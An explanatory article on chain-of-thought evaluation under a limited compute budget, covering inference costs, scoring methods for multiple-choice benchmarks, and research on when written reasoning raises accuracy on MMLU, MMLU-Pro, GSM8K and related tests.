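# Chain-of-thought evaluation on a limited compute budget

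## How a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers and outside testers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice exams in which the model picks one of four or ten options and is scored on the percentage of questions it gets right. Chain-of-thought evaluation lets the model write out intermediate reasoning before choosing an option. The reasoning can change the score substantially, but it also multiplies the amount of text the model produces, which raises the cost. An evaluator with limited money therefore has to decide whether to pay for reasoning, which models to use it with, and how much to allow.

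### One question under three conditions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used of these exams. One of its high-school mathematics questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. The options are 75 (A), 76 (B), 22 (C) and 23 (D). The right answer is B. Someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets that both ends of the list count would choose A.

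The table gives illustrative outputs for the three ways of asking a model this question. Models process text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks and groups of digits. Output length is the number of tokens the model writes.

| Condition | What follows the question in the prompt | Output | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Answer:" | B | 1 token |
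| Prompted chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | Subtracting gives 100 − 25 = 75. Both ends belong to the list, so it holds 75 + 1 = 76 numbers. The answer is (B). | about 50 tokens |
| Reasoning model | Nothing, or a request to finish with a letter | Okay, I need to count the integers from 25 to 100 inclusive. That's 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Wait, let me try the formula on a shorter list … (several more checks) … B | about 1,000 tokens |

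A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. Chat models tend to explain their answers, so the evaluator may have to explicitly tell them not to. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) prompted models to answer immediately, then tracked where the answer appeared in the output to make sure it came early.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The simplest way to elicit it is to add the sentence in the table's second row, which Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). To get the final answer, they needed a second prompt, which gave the model its own reasoning followed by "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". They then took the first capital letter in the output.

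A reasoning model is one that its developer trained to write out long reasoning by default, often in a separate block before the answer. The reasoning text in a single response, excluding the final answer, is called a trace. *Mid-Think* (2026) notes that traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3, two Chinese model families, sit between special tags and commonly open with "Okay" or "Alright".

A thousand tokens for a counting problem is in line with measurements. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, "2+3=?" and got a 901-token response containing 13 separate solutions, the first of which reached 5 within 39 tokens. On grade-school word problems, the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B averaged 220 tokens per response and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,056. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that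 reasoning-trained versions of a model used 10 to 24 times as many tokens as the ordinary instruction-following versions, and gives the example of a 2,400-token output for finding the largest of five numbers. Responses to harder problems are longer still. On the problems in *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 26,200 tokens and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200.

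### From a prompting method to the default

Researchers had models write out solution steps before the term "chain-of-thought prompting" was in use. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of word problems with worked solutions, and trained models to write such solutions. When they instead trained a 6-billion-parameter model to output only the final number, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

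*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the prompting method, which produced the same behaviour without any training. It used few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question (a zero-shot prompt has none). Such examples normally pair a question with a bare answer, but Wei and colleagues wrote eight whose answers included the steps, and the models then wrote out steps too. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when given the standard examples, but worked through to the correct answer, 9, when given the rewritten ones. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a very large Google model of the time, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures tabulated by Kojima and colleagues.

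"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) includes control experiments. In one, the prompt led the model to write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. In another, the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as standard prompting. Extra tokens alone therefore do not explain the gain from written reasoning, at least for 2022 models on the arithmetic problems tested, and the reasoning has to come before the answer. The gain also appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

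By 2024 the prompt was often unnecessary. Sprague and colleagues observed that year that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out their steps by default when given reasoning problems. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, and its successors were trained specifically to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such training process in detail. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For the first version, R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was inside the required tags. Length was not rewarded, yet responses grew steadily to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Over the same training run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Evaluators no longer have to ask models of this kind for reasoning,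 but they do have to take deliberate steps to limit it.

### Why each written token costs so much

A model answers a prompt in two phases, according to the standard account in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025). In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, processing each new token to produce the next, until it produces a special end marker.

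A prompt takes little time to process for its length because all of its tokens exist before the work starts, so the hardware can process them in parallel. According to *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), this stage, called prefill, consists of large matrix multiplications, and processor speed limits how fast it runs. In the next stage, decode, the model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on the one before it. The system caches intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid computing them again, but it spends much of its time fetching them, so memory limits the speed of decode. A pass that yields a single token also leaves most of the processor idle. Serving systems reduce this idle time by handling many requests together, as *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) explains, and an evaluator with thousands of independent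 questions can take full advantage of that.

A direct answer to the question about the list needs little more than the prefill pass, which already produces the letter. The short chain needs about 50 passes and the trace about 1,000. Batching reduces the compute time per question for each pass, but not the number of passes. A longer trace also fills more of the cache, so fewer questions can run at once.

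### Two ways of scoring

An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question without the model writing anything. Log-likelihood scoring chooses the option to which the model gives the highest probability. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, set out the calculation. For a prompt *x* and an option *y* of *m* tokens,

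log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₀, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁), summed over *i* = 0, …, *m* − 1.

Because the text of each option already exists, the model can compute every term in the option's sum of log-probabilities in one parallel pass. When the options are single letters, one pass covers all of them. In MMLU, for example, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator picks whichever of A, B, C and D is the most probable next token. If B has a probability of 0.5 and A has 0.3, the model's answer is recorded as B. The model doesn't have to write a letter itself, so the method is useful for raw models that cannot yet follow instructions. When options are written out in full, each additional token adds a negative term to the sum, so the shortest option tends to score highest. Evaluators often divide by length to correct for this.

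Generate-and-parse scoring lets the model write a response, then extracts the chosen option from the text. The parser in *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) searches for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter, then tries a second pattern, and picks an option at random if both fail. The parser in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents a developer's tests of its own models, tries a longer list of patterns in order of priority. It also has to skip the opening "A: Let's think step by step", where the A stands for "answer" but would otherwise be read as option A. A correct answer in unusual wording can be marked wrong, so this method measures how well a model follows a format as well as its knowledge.

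Chain-of-thought normally requires generate-and-parse scoring, because reasoning can affect the answer letter only after the model has generated that reasoning token by token. The probability of "B" straight after "Answer:" is the probability of a direct answer. An evaluator could still compare letter probabilities at the end of a finished chain, but only after spending the compute to generate it. Companies that sell access to closed models also often withhold the probabilities. As a result, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) applies log-likelihood scoring to models with downloadable weights and scores closed models on generated text, although scores depend on the scoring method as well as on the model.

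In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) compare the computation each method needs by counting the model's forward passes. Scoring K options takes up to K passes, while generating a response takes one for each of its T tokens, and T is usually far larger than K. They converted generative tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading into versions that score a set of given options, and ran them on eight open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Evaluation time fell by a factor of more than 35 on average, and in the most extreme case from nearly two hours to under a minute. They recommend the faster versions for tracking a model during training and do not offer them as a replacement for the originals.

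### Limits, forced answers and votes

The generation limit is the largest number of tokens the evaluator lets a model produce for one question, including both reasoning and answer. The LFM2 developers set it at 8,192 for MMLU-Pro. Truncation occurs when a response reaches this limit and is cut off, often before the model gives an answer letter. The truncation rate is the share of responses that are truncated. A reasoning budget limits only the tokens in the reasoning trace, which leaves room for the answer.

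An evaluator can stop the reasoning early and make the model answer from what it has written so far, which produces a forced answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), the experimenters kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of a finished trace, added a sentence saying roughly that the model now had enough information, and let the model complete the line with its answer.

A compute budget can also be used for several attempts at the same question. Majority voting over k samples (also called self-consistency or cons@k) means sampling k responses and taking the most common answer. It works only if the responses differ, so the software draws each token at random according to its probability. A single-response test often uses greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token. If five responses to the list question end in B, B, A, B and B, the recorded answer is B. In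 *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 responses per question and raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, while generating roughly 40 times as much output.

### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Test questions | Answer format | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | four options | 25% |
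| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to ten options | 10% on ten-option questions |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | four options | 25% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | close to 0% |

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and provides five fixed examples per subject for few-shot prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 14,079 test questions, but *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a version with 14,042.

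Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro because they thought MMLU was too easy and relied too much on recall. They removed the questions that most of a panel of small models answered correctly, added college-level science problems, and had GPT-4-Turbo write more wrong options. Expert reviewers then removed some supposedly wrong options that were actually correct, so only 83% of the questions have the full ten options. The average is 9.47 options per question, so the chance score for the whole benchmark is closer to 11% than to 10%. The benchmark's standard few-shot prompt includes five worked chains of thought.

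GPQA-Diamond is a difficult subset drawn from 448 questions that specialists wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts, with unrestricted web access, did not. The subset is small enough to run with long reasoning traces on a limited compute budget, but each question is worth half a percentage point, so a few lucky answers can change which of two models scores higher.

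GSM8K is a useful contrast because it is not multiple-choice. Its problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and end in a number, so a model cannot work backwards from a list of options, and guessing is almost never correct. Large gains from reasoning on GSM8K are therefore weak evidence of how reasoning will affect scores on a multiple-choice exam.

### The evaluator's problem

The CoT gain is a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought minus its accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options, Kojima and colleagues measured 22.4% accuracy without reasoning and 33.5% with it, a CoT gain of 11.1 points. An evaluator would like to know the gain before using any compute, but measuring it means running both conditions, and the chain-of-thought condition takes more compute.

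An evaluator testing five models on MMLU with a fixed budget needs about 14,000 output tokens per model for direct answers, about 2.8 million for chains of 200 tokens, and about 14 million for traces of 1,000 tokens. If the budget can't cover traces for all five models, the evaluator can lower the generation limit and accept some truncation, put fewer questions to every model, or let only some of the models reason. The last choice produces a mixed-condition table, a results table in which some models have scores with chain-of-thought and others without it. A ten-point gap between two rows of such a table may come from the models, the reasoning, or both.

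## When chain-of-thought prompting raises multiple-choice accuracy

An evaluator can roughly predict how much CoT will raise accuracy by looking at a benchmark's questions, before generating any reasoning. Ordinary models, which reason at length only when prompted to, gain tens of points on questions that need calculation and one or two points on questions that need recall. Reasoning models are a separate case. Nearly all the measurements in this section come from models released in 2024, and even experiments published in 2026 used small open models of that generation.

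### Results from 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that reported scores for the same model on the same dataset with and without CoT. Those papers contain 1,218 such comparisons. Where a paper included several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best one for each condition. They excluded majority voting and all other methods that sample more than one response.

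CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking whether a coin ends up heads or tails), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across these three groups, the average score was 45.5 with direct answers and 56.9 with CoT. On all other tasks, it was 56.1 with direct answers and 56.8 with CoT. Sprague and colleagues do not consider this 0.7-point difference a real advantage for CoT, which uses more computation. They argue that a fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts.

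Some of the exceptions involve calculation or logic even though they appear to test something else. One task that looks like spatial reasoning mostly requires counting steps. Each moral scenarios question in MMLU asks about two separate situations, so the model has to judge both and then find the option that matches both judgments.

A survey like this depends on what researchers choose to publish, and those proposing a CoT method have little reason to report datasets where it didn't help. If this bias exists, it inflates the gains, which makes the near-zero gain outside mathematical, symbolic and logical reasoning more believable.

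### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy across all 14.

| Type of dataset | Examples | Direct answer | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, FOLIO | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
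| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law-school admission questions | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, PIQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The mathematical average would be higher without GPQA. All 14 models scored between 18% and 29% on it in both conditions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores this close to chance cannot show whether reasoning helps on GPQA.

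For the 13 datasets in the bottom three rows, Sprague and colleagues tested whether each model's gain was statistically significant. The gain was significant in 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 26 of these, out of a possible 28. The gains on these two exams are therefore real, even though one might expect none on tests of broad knowledge.

Parsing failures account for some of the larger gains in the full results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, GPT-4o Mini scored 82.6% with direct answers and 93.3% with CoT. But the parser found no answer in 10.0% of the direct responses, and it read every CoT response. If unreadable responses were counted as wrong, GPT-4o Mini got about 92% of its readable direct answers right, and comparing only the readable responses reduces the gain from 10.7 points to about 1.5. The same correction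 removes almost all of Qwen 2 7B's 8.6-point gain on that dataset. Parsing failures can also make CoT appear to lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.4 points lower on CommonsenseQA with CoT, but the parser could not read 8.6% of its CoT responses, compared with 1.1% of its direct ones.

### Equals signs in MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Averaged over the 14 models, CoT raised accuracy by 3.2 points on MMLU and 10.3 on MMLU-Pro. To find out where the gain came from, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in each question and in the model's reasoning to predict which questions CoT turns from wrong to right. Through the classifier they found that the presence of an equals sign predicted this as well as all the words together. They then split each benchmark by whether "=" appears in the question or the response.

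The table shows the split for half of the models. The gains differ slightly from those above because this analysis leaves out questions with no readable answer.

| Model | MMLU gain | Part of it from "=" questions | MMLU-Pro gain | Part of it from "=" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 9.8% | 1.6 | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 52.9% | 12.4 | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 94.0% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
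| GPT-4o Mini | 5.2 | 66.9% | 20.6 | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 57.6% | 17.7 | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 72.1% | 16.2 | 91.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 51.9% | 10.0 | 85.7% |

Sprague and colleagues say in their introduction that as much as 95% of the MMLU gain from chain-of-thought prompting comes from questions with an equals sign. People who cite the paper tend to drop "as much as". Across the 14 models, the share ranged from 9.8% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. The 95% figure is closer to the median on MMLU-Pro, which is about 89%.

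Dividing each group's contribution by its share of the questions gives the gain within the group. On MMLU, about 10% of questions involve an equals sign, and CoT raised average accuracy by about 21 points on those questions and 1.7 points on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, about 42% of questions involve an equals sign, and the gains were 25 points and 2.3 points. The gains within each group are therefore similar on both exams, and MMLU-Pro shows a larger overall gain mostly because its proportion of calculation questions is about four times as high.

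Subject labels are a poorer guide to how much chain-of-thought prompting will help. With it, Llama 3.1 70B gained 23.8 points on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions (44.5% to 68.3%) and also 23.8 on its business questions (44.0% to 67.8%), many of which are calculations about money.

Because CoT gains are larger on MMLU-Pro, testing models there with direct answers can hide differences between them, even when all are prompted the same way. With direct answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o all scored between 55.0% and 57.4%, and Gemini was first. With CoT, Claude scored 73.4% and GPT-4o 72.1%, while Gemini and Llama scored around 65%, a gap of about eight points.

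The direct prompt also affects the measured gain. Adding five solved examples raised Qwen 2 72B's direct score on MMLU-Pro from 44.3% to 51.6% and left its CoT score almost unchanged, so the gain from CoT fell from 18.5 points to 10.9. Few-shot prompts made little difference to which datasets benefit from CoT, but an evaluator who compares CoT with a weak direct prompt will overstate the gain.

### Planning and execution

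A model solving a word problem has to work out what to calculate and then calculate it. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps by having models write a short Python program as a plan. The model then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program step by step, or handed it to a computer to run. They used GSM8K and GSM8K-Hard, a version with larger numbers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

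| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% |
| Write a program, then answer at once | 42.2% | 15.8% |
| Write a program, then work through it in text | 94.7% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary CoT | 96.1% | 47.8% |
| Write a program and run it | 94.4% | 68.0% |

Having a plan added three points, while carrying it out in writing added more than fifty on GSM8K. Most of the benefit of CoT on these problems therefore comes from writing down intermediate results, and a real interpreter works much better when the numbers get large. The advantage of tools was less consistent on formal logic. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, the same model scored 69.5% directly, 72.4% with CoT and 70.0% with an automated theorem prover. The prover did worse than CoT partly because 16.7% of the specifications the model wrote for it failed to run.

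This explains the split within MMLU. A question about the capital of a country has no calculation to carry out.

### More steps, larger gains, up to a point

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested whether the gain grows with the number of steps that depend on one another. The study ran three models on 800 questions from each of four benchmarks. Models could write at most 32 tokens in the direct condition (64 on MATH, whose answers need special formatting) and 2,048 in the CoT condition. The table gives the CoT gain in points.

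| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.0 | 59.9 | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| MATH | 67.5 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 60.5 |
| MMLU | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The MMLU figure of 3.2 points equals the average for the 14 models in Sprague and colleagues' study. The match may be partly luck, because Kurtulush took questions in order instead of at random. MMLU files usually group questions by subject, so 800 questions taken in order may cover only a few of the 57 subjects.

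Kurtulush sorted the questions in the mathematics benchmarks by the number of steps in their solutions. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B's direct accuracy was 54.2% for one-step problems, 53.8% for two or three steps, 18.0% for four to six and 7.1% for seven or more. With CoT, its accuracy stayed above 91% in every group, though the longest group has only 14 problems. The gap also appeared on GSM-Symbolic, a version of the benchmark with different names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain it. The study has no such breakdown for MMLU or ARC-Challenge, where the sorting method put every question in the one-step group. As Kurtulush acknowledges, high direct scores on those two benchmarks could also reflect exposure during training or clues in the wording.

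Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared CoT with direct answering on a wider range of material: GSM8K, the commonsense test StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. On average, CoT raised accuracy from 46% to 69% for Llama 3.1 8B, using 197 tokens per question, and from 52% to 77% for Qwen 2.5 7B, using 245. A direct answer took about one token. The table shows Qwen's results on a selection of tasks.

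| Task | Direct answer | CoT | Tokens with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 2% | 89% | 260 |
| Tracking three swapped objects | 27% | 82% | 214 |
| Counting objects | 49% | 79% | 117 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 76% | 88% | 174 |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 50% | 52% | 426 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 70% | 75% | 223 |
| Recommending a similar film | 66% | 60% | 381 |

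The number of tokens a model generates is a poor predictor of how much CoT helps. Qwen used 381 tokens per question on film recommendations and lost six points, but gained 30 points on counting objects with only 117. Problems that need more steps don't always show a larger gain either. Ordering seven objects takes more deduction than ordering three, but Qwen gained only two points with seven because its written reasoning often went wrong as well. Llama's gain also fell, from 23 points with three objects to 12 with seven. CoT is most useful on problems that are too long to answer at once but short enough for the model to finish without a mistake.

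Mehrafarin and Konstas also raised Llama's average to 85% with only 19 tokens per question by adjusting the model's internal state once before it answered. This suggests that a model can reach the answer without writing a long chain. However, they built each adjustment from a finished chain, using the answer key to identify which parts led to the right answer, so nobody can use the method to score an exam.

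### Two explanations

One explanation for these results is that written reasoning lets a model do more serial computation, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers (28 in Qwen-2.5-7B). A calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can handle cannot be completed in one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

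Kurtulush takes this idea from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. It concerns a transformer with *L* layers and *H* attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head handles *d* numbers, stored with *p* bits of precision. On a prompt of *n* tokens, the network cannot carry out a certain chain of *L* dependent lookups if

*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)).

The exponent is so small that the limit only applies to prompts far longer than any used in practice. For Qwen-2.5-7B, *n* would have to be about 10 to the power of 10³⁴. Kurtulush therefore uses the theorem as motivation and does not derive any scores from it. A CoT response also uses more computation overall, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that from the benefit of writing results down. A control experiment by Wei and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They had models write dots,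 which also gave the models extra passes but did not improve results.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, offer a statistical explanation that treats reasoning as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. A state might be a running total. Each step has its own table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The prompt contains *n* solved examples, which show every step for CoT but only the start and end for direct answering. An idealised solver counts how often each state follows another in these examples, then picks the most common outcome. Wang, Dong and Lei ask how many examples the solver needs to be right with probability 1 − *δ*.

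With direct answers, the number grows as

log(*k*/*δ*) / (*μ* · Δ_Q²),

where *k* is the number of possible states and *μ* is the probability of the rarest starting state. Δ_Q is the margin at the end of the chain: the probability of the right final state minus that of its closest rival. With CoT, if every step follows the same rule, the number grows as

(1/*T*) · (1/(*π* · Δ_P²) + 1/*π*²) · log(*k*/*δ*),

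leaving out a correction for where the chain starts. Here *T* is the number of steps, *π* is the long-run probability of the rarest state, and Δ_P is the margin for a single step.

CoT has two advantages in this model. Each example shows the same rule *T* times, which accounts for the division by *T*. The margin for a single step is also usually wider than the margin at the end. Suppose there are two states and each step goes the right way with probability 0.8. The margin for one step is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but over four steps it shrinks to 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Because the number of examples needed scales with the inverse square of the margin, direct answering needs about 21 times as many from this difference alone. If each step is right with probability 0.7, the factor is about 244, so noisier steps favour CoT.

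If each step follows a different rule, the examples no longer reinforce one another and the division by *T* no longer applies. CoT can still raise accuracy if the single-step margins are wide enough, but it can also lower it, because an intermediate step is sometimes less certain than the final outcome.

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on invented number rules, repeated addition and questions such as which city ranks third in the second-largest state. CoT helped more when both steps used the same rule, for example when city and state were both ranked by population. Their theory is about learning from examples in the prompt, and many exam prompts have none, so it applies to MMLU only by analogy. A large gain also doesn't require a repeated rule, since GSM8K problems mix several operations and still show gains of around 60 points.

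### A recall question and a calculation question

A question might ask which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options oxygen (A), nitrogen (B), argon (C) and carbon dioxide (D). With CoT, the model might write that the atmosphere is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen before choosing B, but it needs the same fact to choose B directly. On the serial account, the question takes one lookup, which fits into a single pass. On the Markov account, the chain has one step, so an example with the steps shown contains nothing that a direct example lacks. Both accounts predict that CoT will improve accuracy by about zero. If the model does not know the composition of the atmosphere, it cannot work out the answer by writing more, although it may rule out an option or two.

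Now suppose a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then takes 10% off the new price, and a customer buys three. The options for the total are $240 (A), $270 (B), $276 (C) and $300 (D). Written out, the solution is

80 × 1.25 = 100; 100 × 0.9 = 90; 90 × 3 = 270.

The answer is B. Each wrong option matches a shortcut. Ignoring both price changes gives $240, adding the percentages to get a 15% rise gives $276, and forgetting the discount gives $300. A model that answers directly has to complete three dependent multiplications before it produces a letter. The serial account predicts a clear gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and a larger one if the question had six steps. The Markov account also predicts a gain, since each step is a multiplication, and would predict a larger one if the question applied the same percentage rise three times.

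Answer options help somewhat when a model answers directly, because it can estimate the size of the result and discard options that look wrong. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B's direct accuracy was 18.5% on GSM8K, which has no options, and 46.8% on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, which do. With CoT, it scored 85.4% and 88.4%. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions mainly because the direct score was higher.

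### Tasks on which reasoning lowers accuracy

People do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested whether the same is true of models. In one task, models were given 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them. People can learn to do this without being able to explain how. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 65.9% to 57.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that did not get worse.

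The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for the reasoning model o1-preview. Because these are different models, the drop cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

CoT also lowered the accuracy of all six image-reading models that Liu and colleagues tested on matching faces, a task where a verbal description loses the details that matter. When models had to learn labels that broke an otherwise simple pattern, they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice with CoT. Liu and colleagues also chose three tasks on which deliberation hurts people's performance for reasons that should not apply to models, such as limited working memory. They reported no harm from CoT on these in 2024, but the conference version of the paper (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed effects, some of them negative. Harm to people from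 deliberation therefore suggests where CoT may hurt models, but does not reliably predict it.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that CoT did worse than direct answering on a different kind of problem. They gave 16 models input-output pairs that followed a hidden rule, then asked for the output of a new input. Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average over nine datasets, and the gap widened with more examples on the two datasets where they varied the number.

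Their follow-up experiments suggest two causes. The first is that reasoning puts text between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When Zheng and colleagues moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy recovered, though not to the level of direct answers. The second is that models were bad at stating the rule. On one dataset they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their CoT answers were right. Some correct answers evidently came from the unspoken pattern matching that direct answering relies on, despite the reasoning.

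None of this is good evidence about exams like MMLU. Some of the tasks offer fixed choices, but they depend on finding a pattern in examples or images. The solved examples in an MMLU prompt mostly show the format, and the model doesn't need to infer a hidden rule from them. One of the nine datasets is called ARC, but it is a set of grid puzzles unrelated to the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Kurtulush had predicted that CoT might lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but found no loss in any of the six results.

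CoT can also lower accuracy on ordinary text questions with fixed options, but these losses are smaller and occur mostly on questions of taste and judgement. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that CoT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by ten points on film recommendations and nine on choosing the funniest misspelling of a name. Qwen 2.5 7B lost six and three points on the same tasks.

### A rule for predicting the gain

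The within-group gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro suggest a simple estimate. If *c* is the share of questions whose solution involves written calculation, then for an ordinary model

expected CoT gain ≈ 23*c* + 2(1 − *c*) points.

The 23 and the 2 are rounded averages of the figures for the two exams. To estimate *c*, an evaluator can run one cheap model with CoT on a sample of questions and measure the share of responses that contain an equals sign. The choice of model makes little difference, since the share ranged from 8% to 11% across models on MMLU and from 35% to 44% on MMLU-Pro. Reading a sample by hand also works and is safer than relying on subject names.

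The rule predicts a gain of about 4 points on MMLU and about 11 on MMLU-Pro. Both are close to the measured averages, as expected, because the rule comes from the same data. ARC-Challenge is a fairer check. Its questions need almost no calculation, so the rule predicts a gain of about 2 points, and Kurtulush measured 1.4. The rule also predicts a gain of 2 points on CommonsenseQA, but Sprague and colleagues' models lost 1.3 on average, partly because of unreadable responses.

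The rule underestimates the gain from CoT on mathematics tests without answer options. On GSM8K, Sprague and colleagues' 14 models averaged about 32% with direct answers and 84% with CoT, a gain of 52 points, while the rule predicts at most 23. It also underestimates the gain on questions that need several steps of reasoning but no equations. For example, GPT-4o went from 70.8% to 87.6% on MuSR's murder mysteries, in which the model has to combine motive, means and opportunity. The rule overestimates the gain when the questions are too hard for the model even with reasoning, as with ordering seven objects, or when direct answers are already close to the maximum score. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 12.4 points on elementary mathematics because it started at 82.3%.

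Applying the rule to a single model causes the most serious error. On MMLU-Pro, the measured gain ranged from 0.3 points for Llama 2 7B to 19.7 for GPT-4o Mini, so adding the estimated 11 points to a direct score would put Llama 2 7B almost 11 points too high and GPT-4o Mini about 9 too low. An evaluator can still use the estimate to decide whether a benchmark is worth running with CoT.

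## What reasoning models gain on multiple-choice questions

The estimate of 23 points for calculation questions and 2 for the rest assumes that a model writes no reasoning unless the evaluator asks for it. Reasoning models break this assumption because they may generate thousands of hidden tokens before giving an answer that looks immediate. They can therefore reason even when prompted to answer directly, so the difference between their scores with direct and step-by-step prompts no longer measures how much reasoning improves accuracy.

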